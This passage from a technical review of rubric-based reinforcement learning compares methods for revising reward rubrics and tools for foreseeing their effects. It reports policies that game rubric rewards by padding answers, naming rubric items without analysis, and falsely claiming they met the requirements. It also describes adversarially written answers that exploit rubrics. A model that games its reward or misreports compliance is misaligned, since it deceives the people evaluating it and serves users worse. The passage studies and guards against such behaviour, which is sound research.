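| Full MetaRubric | 13.0 | 26.4 |

Training with the final rubric from the start recovered only 5.0% of the full method's gain on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on dental imaging, and did no better than training with the original rubric. The researchers conclude that the sequence of revisions contributes to the method's success, because a requirement emphasised late in training may teach something different when it applies from the first step. This is plausible, since a criterion written for an error that appears late in training may not distinguish between early answers. But each result comes from a single run, and the test didn't include the same revisions in a different order.

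The researchers also froze the text and the weights separately. Freezing the text hurt performance more than freezing the weights on HealthBench-Hard, but the reverse was true on dental imaging. This is fairly direct evidence that clearer wording can help without new requirements, although the reward also included an evidence check and a question-answering score.

### Adding criteria found in the policy's answers

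Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, keeps the original criteria and adds new ones at every training step. It pairs answers from the current policy with answers from a control, which can be the initial model or the policy from the previous step. A language model lists the differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Eight comparisons yield about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed.

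The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general and scientific prompts with human-written rubrics. OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria during training, beat training on those rubrics alone by up to 8 points across their own test sets and public benchmarks. On their own test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and the rubrics contained none of the added criteria, so the gains there did not come simply from meeting those criteria.

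Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum over all relevant criteria, some of which the rubric omits. The error in the training update then has an upper limit:

error ≤ (typical size of the policy's gradient) × (total absolute weight of the missing criteria)

Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit, but that doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The result also doesn't cover added criteria that are wrong or that a grader misreads.

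The gains also can't be attributed to wording, because the added criteria bring new content and reduce the relative influence of the original ones. The general rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria, so eight additions would make up over 40% of the new list. The benefit may depend on sampling. In CoCA's tests with eight answers per prompt, OnlineRubrics averaged 53.1 over three medical benchmarks, slightly below a fixed rubric's 53.6.

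Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, use a similar idea to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports. A language model first writes criteria from search results, and these stay in place throughout training. During training, the language model also reads all the policy's answers to a prompt and the search results behind them. It then adds positive criteria for useful new findings and negative ones for common faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look more accurate.

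The method keeps the list from growing by dropping added criteria that give every answer the same score. Of the rest, it keeps only those whose scores vary most. It can therefore drop a criterion that forbids copying once the policy stops copying, and the model that writes the criteria would have to identify copying again if it returned.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. This gain includes the effects of the initial criteria and of separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so it does not show how much the changing criteria contributed, let alone their wording.

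### Comparing strong answers before training

Criteria can also come from answers from stronger models. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) refine each rubric before training starts. They use the current rubric to score a pool of answers from strong models, then ask a language model to revise the criteria so that they distinguish between the two best answers. They repeat the process with the revised rubric.

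They focus on the best answers because of how reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes a policy. In theory, the optimum is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 0.9 gains about 55 times as much probability, relative to its starting probability, as one with a reward of 0.5. A mistake among the highest-scoring answers therefore does far more damage than one among the lowest-scoring.

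The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model:

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Refined with four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5 |
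| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

The most refined rubrics also delayed the start of the decline in win rate from about step 60 to about step 160, but they did not prevent it.

These refinements include several kinds of change. Replacing vague language with specific requirements made up 6.2% of them, adding penalties 6.6%, and adjusting weights or scoring 8.9%. The largest category, at 16.7%, was requiring explicit statements or justifications. In one medical case, the revision added new content, a requirement to mention urgent imaging. The results support comparing strong answers when writing a rubric, but they don't show that better phrasing caused the gains.

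### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the wording of every criterion unchanged but varies which ones count. At each step, a program removes a random part of the rubric from the reward, keeping at least three criteria. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same subset. This is meant to stop the policy from relying on a template that satisfies one particular criterion, because that criterion often earns no reward.

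A simple calculation gives this idea some support. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points because of a single criterion, while another leads by 10 points spread evenly over ten criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of counting, both lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 10, so its standard deviation is 5, while the second's is only about 1.6. The reward for the narrow advantage is much noisier, which should slow learning from it. The researchers regard this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

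They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the 8-billion-parameter model, hiding about half the criteria gave these results:

| Test | Best score, full rubric | Best score, dropout | Average late in training, full rubric | Average late in training, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

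Dropout mainly reduced the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, the score still fell by 16.4 points with dropout, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Late in the full-rubric run, every answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. On HealthBench-Hard, hiding about 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what matters.

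Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing, as in RubricHub's red-foot rubric, removing each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar text and removing them together raises this to 50%. This version improved the stronger judge's scores further in both fields and at all three model sizes.

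These gains can't come from better wording, because no text, requirement or weight changes. In CoCA and MetaRubric, part of the benefit of rewriting may come from giving the policy a less predictable target. A control that varies the criteria at random by a similar amount would make their results easier to interpret.

*Rubric Dropout* also raises some doubt about methods that favour criteria on which answers differ. It tested POW3R, which gives such criteria more weight. Late in training, the policy scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard with POW3R and 28.2 with the unchanged rubric. The researchers suggest that answers may differ most on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. DR Tulu also ranks criteria higher when answers differ on them, but it can add penalties for the exploits it finds.

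### When the reviser shares the grader's blind spots

Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops and make the result depend on the evaluator. If one model revises the criteria and also grades the answers, a fault it can't recognise may never enter the rubric. The same model, or a close relative, often fills several roles:

| Method | Writes or revises criteria | Grades in training | Judges the main results |
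|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 on the rubric tests |
| MetaRubric | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own test sets |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Each benchmark's official method |
| *Chasing the Tail* | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 for win rates |

MetaRubric is the clearest case because GPT-5.4-mini proposes the revisions, checks their meaning and supplies the reference verdicts used to decide whether to accept them. In the deletion test, the same model often gave credit for missing content. Using separate calls with different instructions may catch some of its errors but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

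However, a grader's errors don't always make a revision worse. If a loose grader credits every answer, CoCA treats the criterion as saturated and makes it stricter, which might close the loophole. If an overly literal grader rejects every answer, CoCA loosens the wording, which might allow good answers to earn credit. The danger is greatest for faults that neither the reviser nor the grader notices, such as a plausible but false medical claim.

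Tests with other judges are somewhat reassuring. Three models that took no part in CoCA's training all scored it higher than a fixed rubric, by 2.7 to 4.0 points on average over three medical benchmarks. These scores are for the full method, so they don't confirm the small effect of rewriting alone. MetaRubric also improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with known answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO. But other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric without revising the rubric.

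## How can a designer foresee the effect of a wording?

Revising criteria during training corrects a bad wording only after the policy has begun to learn from it, but a designer can spot some problems earlier. Reading the rubric takes almost no effort, regrading edited answers takes some calls to the grader, and a trial run takes hours on expensive hardware, so it makes sense to do them in that order. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

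### Sort the criteria and add up the weights

A designer can start by sorting criteria into the presence-based and absence-based types described earlier and adding up the weight of each. The totals alone are a poor forecast, because a policy can meet some criteria much more easily than others. A better estimate also uses the share of each type that the base model does not yet meet, which takes a small sample of graded answers:

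expected gain = weight × share not yet met × fraction of that share the policy learns to meet

The last factor is unknown before training, but earlier runs give a rough idea. These fractions are calculated from the results that Mahmoud and colleagues report for their medical policy with a strong grader:

| Type of criterion | Fraction learned, RubricHub | Fraction learned, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
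| Safety disclaimer | 47% | 20% |
| Topic mention | 36% | 14% |
| List of items | 25% | 16% |
| Specific assertion | 16% | 13% |
| Style | 12% | 3% |
| Verified correctness | 5% | 15% |
| Constraint | −16% | −17% |

Suppose disclaimers and specific assertions each have 30% of a rubric's weight, and the base model meets a quarter of each. At the RubricHub rates, the policy would gain about 11 points of reward from disclaimers and 4 from assertions. The rates come from one training run, so the order of the criterion types matters more than the exact numbers. Disclaimers improve most on both sets of prompts, and the policy gets worse at meeting constraints on both.

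### Edit some answers and grade them again

Sorting the criteria shows what they contain, but not what the grader will accept. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the grader without any training. The researchers took the untrained 4B model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of change at a time, and recorded how the reward moved on a 100-point scale.

With the ordinary weighted sum, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the topic changed it by −0.4. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning raised it by 1.1, so changes of about a point are probably noise. An answer that drops its main recommendation and adds one medical term would score about 6 points higher than the original.

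The researchers repeated the edits with other rewards, and they also trained models on all of these rewards. That makes it possible to compare the forecasts with what happened:

| Reward | Name an item | Add a needless test | Drop the key advice | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +7.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with a scope criterion | +3.0 | −4.6 | −0.5 | 34.2 |
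| ProRubric | +2.2 | −5.8 | −2.2 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | +1.8 | −2.7 | −1.1 | 36.3 |
| One rating for the whole list | +1.4 | −4.5 | −1.2 | 36.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with a scope criterion | −3.9 | −9.4 | −0.2 | 43.1 |

(The scope criterion is the fixed one that requires an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.)

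Across these seven rewards, the score given for naming an item has a correlation of −0.93 with appropriateness after training. That is impressive for a test that needs no training, but most of the correlation comes from the first and last rows. The five rewards in between are not in the right order. The test could therefore help a designer spot a very bad reward, but probably not choose between two decent ones.

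It also worked less well across domains. The researchers compared the payment for naming an item with the payment for adding real but unrequested material:

| Domain | Name an item | Add unrequested material | First as a share of second | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 7% | +16.0 |
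| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −8% | −11.2 |

The share of the reward that an answer can earn by merely naming a rubric item ranks medicine, dialogue and writing in the right order, but it wrongly ranks science as the safest, when science declined more than dialogue. Naming an item left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers, but adding unrequested material still raised it. This explains why science declined but not why writing improved, since unrequested material raised the writing reward even more. An edit test shows which changes raise the reward, but someone still has to judge whether readers would mind them.

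To compare two wordings, a designer can make the same edits to the same answers and grade the edited answers under both wordings. One of the edits has to be a paraphrase, because it shows how much the reward moves by chance. The placement of added text doesn't seem to matter much. In medicine, appended text earned 41.4 points and text of similar length worked into the answer earned 40.3, though only 35 prompts allowed a close comparison.

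### Put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt

A designer can also put the criteria in the base model's instructions to see what an answer written for the rubric looks like. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this and told the model to follow the criteria closely without mentioning them, its score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science.

They did this to check a measure of training progress, so it is an inference that the answers preview the effect of training, and nobody has compared them with the same model's answers after training. But the method takes little effort, and some faults should be obvious from reading the answers. If every answer to a simple question about a red foot contains "dependent rubor" and a section titled "What to Expect Next", the designer knows which criteria to change. A judge who has not seen the rubric could also compare these answers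 with the base model's ordinary ones.

The preview probably exaggerates some effects. In the medical run with a weak grader, the policy's score without the criteria never rose above 0.38, about a quarter of the way from 0.25 to 0.75. The preview will also miss habits that come from the grader, such as self-praise, because the base model sees only the text, not the grader's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions told the model to stay truthful and safe even if a criterion required otherwise. A designer looking for problems should leave that instruction out, because the reward doesn't enforce it.

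### Attack the rubric

A preview shows what a cooperative model does with a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the worst answer the rubric would accept. In its method, RubricArmor, one language model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the user. The attack succeeds if the grader gives full marks and a separate judge, shown neither the criteria nor the scores, agrees that the answer has a serious defect.

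Another model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect. The method accepts the change only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the rubric still allows valid answers. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

In one example, the original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia loses no marks. The repair is to add a criterion. In another example, a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't include the correct one, so a wrong definition earns full marks. The repair is to put the correct definition in the criterion, which is closer to a change of wording than adding a new criterion is.

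Yang and colleagues measured the quality of the rubrics by how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. Across nine test sets, the rubrics did so 77.1% of the time on average with RubricArmor, 74.0% with the best competing method and 70.1% when a model wrote them directly from the prompt. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain did not come from much longer rubrics.

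Writing out the bad answer was important. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, and on two of the nine test sets it was lower than with the original rubrics. A designer who asks a model "what is wrong with this rubric?" may therefore get criteria that lower the scores of good answers.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor had the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though it led by less than a point on eight of those 13. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with the directly written rubrics and 33.6% with RubricArmor. The length adjustment suggests that the gain did not come only from longer answers. However, the same model served as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so a false claim it can't recognise would survive every round.

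Requiring full marks is also too strict for a long weighted rubric. In the chest-pain example, the page about heartburn earned only 0.6, so it would not count as a successful attack, yet GRPO reinforced it because it scored above the group's average. A more useful test for such rubrics is whether a bad answer can outscore a good one.

A designer can also write a few attacks by hand. Yu and colleagues give instructions for writing answers that discuss the method but avoid the final answer, fluent answers on the wrong subject, and plausible answers that are confidently wrong. If any of these answers scores well, the rubric needs revision.

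### Estimate how hard each criterion is

A criterion affects the update only if some answers in a group meet it and others don't. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the policy and the data.

They adapt item response theory, which test designers use to describe exam questions. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with this probability:

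probability = Φ(a × (z − b))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty passes 50% of the time. With a = 1, an answer one unit above the difficulty passes 84% of the time, and an answer one unit below it passes 16% of the time.

A small network trained on earlier verdicts predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Its predictions of difficulty had a rank correlation of only 0.38 to 0.48 with the difficulty observed in graded answers. The text therefore helps to predict difficulty, but not well enough to reject a criterion without trying it.

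Sampling answers is far more reliable than predicting pass rates from text. Yazdani and colleagues found that pass rates from separate batches of eight answers had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.96 over all criteria, and about 0.71 for criteria that were neither very easy nor very hard. A designer who already has the policy and the grader should therefore grade eight answers per prompt and count how many pass each criterion. Predictions from text are more useful for sorting a huge collection or reducing grader calls during training.

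The predictions worked as part of a training reward. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward that estimates each answer's quality from all its verdicts scored 1.7 points higher on the share of criteria met than one trained with ordinary GRPO. On most of the harder criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points, and the answers were usually shorter. For two other policies, the two methods' overall scores were almost equal. Each setting had only one training run. The gains also depend on the new way of combining verdicts, so they are weak evidence that a designer can foresee difficulty from wording.

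### Run a short trial

Only training shows how the policy responds. A fair trial of two wordings changes only the text of the criteria and keeps the weights, grader, prompts and starting model the same. None of the studies here ran quite this trial. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came closest, rewriting science criteria one by one while keeping each weight and the ordinary sum. Appropriateness rose by 2.1 points with one random seed and 1.6 with another, but both intervals included zero.

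Effects of that size are hard to detect. In the medical runs, scores from different seeds typically had a standard deviation of two or three points. If the standard deviation is 2.5, two wordings must differ by almost 6 points to be distinguishable from chance with three seeds each, and by about 3 points with six seeds each.

A trial can be shorter than a full run. Mahmoud and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs took about a day and a half on 16 H100 processors for 475 steps, so six runs of 50 steps would take roughly a day on the same machines. Most of the early fall in appropriateness under the weighted sum happened within 50 steps, so a trial of that length could catch similar damage. It would miss habits that develop more slowly, since even the fastest planted preference took 68 steps to take hold. Continuing one run per wording for several hundred steps would reduce that risk.

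The trial needs measures that neither rubric affects:

- **Length:** characters per answer, and the share of answers that hit the token limit.
- **Hedging:** hedges per thousand characters, so that longer answers don't automatically count as more cautious.
- **Headings and claims of compliance:** the share of answers that open with a heading or say that they meet the requirements.
- **Preference without the rubric:** comparisons with the base model's answers by judges from at least two model families.

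*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a good procedure for the last measure. The judge sees only the user's prompt and two anonymous answers. It compares the answers in both orders, and a win counts only if it picks the same answer each time. The designer should decide on the judge's instructions before the trial, because different instructions can reverse the result.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) gives a simple method for estimating how much a claim of compliance raises an answer's score. In that study, a policy claimed more and more often that it had satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing. The researchers flagged such answers by searching for key phrases, then had a model grade them again with instructions not to reward the claim alone. The resulting drop in score is the estimate.

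Someone should also read answers from several checkpoints. Wang and colleagues found that a habit is often obvious by the last checkpoint, but that comparing only the first and last can't show when it began. In their successful audits, an AI agent looked across the whole run, picked a suspicious habit, and then narrowed down the interval in which it appeared. A person can do the same, and should start with habits that are already more common in good answers than in others, as measured by the odds ratio. The method worked for repeated words and templates but may not work for subtler faults.

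### Watch the full run

A wording that passes the trial can still cause trouble later. *Rubric Dropout* suggests grading answers to prompts unlike the training data every 20 steps, using both the training grader and a stronger one from another model family. A useful measure is the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects. A widening gap between the two graders is the warning sign, because a training grader that is always slightly lenient produces a constant gap.

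Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap needs no second grader. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, 10 for each of 300 prompts. The same policy then calculates how probable those answers are with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, that token contributes ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22, to the gap. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's output without the rubric becomes more like its output with the rubric.

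In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward given by three frontier models. Two quantities that both rise during training often correlate, so the turning points are better evidence. With weak graders, the gap stopped closing midway through training, and its best value came within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' reward. The training grader's own reward gave no such signal. Longer answers don't explain this, since answers grew most in the weak-grader runs, where the gap stopped closing.

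The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning what the criteria require, but because it is measured against the rubric, it cannot show that the criteria require the wrong things. Only a judgment made without the rubric can show that. In the medical run with a strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, but despite this apparent progress, judges without the rubric mostly preferred the base model's answers.

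### A worked rewrite

Suppose a user with a cold asks whether to take some leftover amoxicillin, an antibiotic. A designer has written four criteria and wants to improve the wording without changing the weights:

| Weight | Original | Rewrite | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Discusses whether antibiotics help with a cold | Tells the user not to take the leftover amoxicillin | More answers give a clear "no" |
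| 3 | Names at least three viruses that cause colds | States that antibiotics do not work against the viruses that cause colds | Lists of viruses stop paying |
| 2 | Advises consulting a healthcare professional | Names at least one symptom that would be a reason to see a doctor | A stock reminder stops paying |
| 1 | Is thorough and uses clear headings | Stays within the question the user asked | Less padding |

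A short answer says not to take the tablets, explains that antibiotics don't work against cold viruses, and tells the user to see a doctor if breathing becomes difficult. A long answer has headings, names four viruses, explains that antibiotics don't work against them and recommends consulting a professional, but never tells the user what to do with the tablets. Under the original rubric, the short answer scores 0.6 and the long one 1.0. Under the rewritten rubric, they score 1.0 and 0.3.

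The prediction for the first criterion has only indirect support. Topic mentions were among the easiest criteria for Mahmoud and colleagues' policy to learn, and weak graders often accept answers that mention the topic without making the claim. But no experiment has trained a policy on both kinds of wording. The change helps only if some sampled answers already say "no". The designer can check this by grading eight sampled answers.

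The second prediction has better support. In the edit tests, naming an item raised scores substantially under the medical rubrics but not at all under the science rubrics, where a name was rarely enough to meet a criterion. The new criterion could still encourage a long explanation of how antibiotics work if a grader requires more than one sentence, so a plain one-sentence answer is worth testing.

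No experiment directly supports the third prediction. It follows because a generic reminder names no symptom, and because one symptom is enough for full credit, so listing ten would not raise the score if the grader interprets "at least one" correctly.

The fourth change, the only one with evidence from training, resembles the scope criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Adding that criterion to the weighted sum more than halved the reward for naming an item and raised appropriateness after training, but it mostly penalized length. The grader failed 54.0% of the base model's answers on this criterion, 81.7% after the researchers added rubric terms, but only 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence. A stronger model checked a sample of the base model's failures and judged 52.0% of them unjustified. So a designer should not expect this criterion to protect the advice about the tablets,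 which depends on the first change.

The scope criterion's weight is probably too small as well. It has a tenth of the total weight here, but it had a fifth in a rubric that ProRubric would divide into four groups. A weight of 2.25 would match that share, but the designer would then be testing a new weight and a new wording together, so the weight needs a separate trial.
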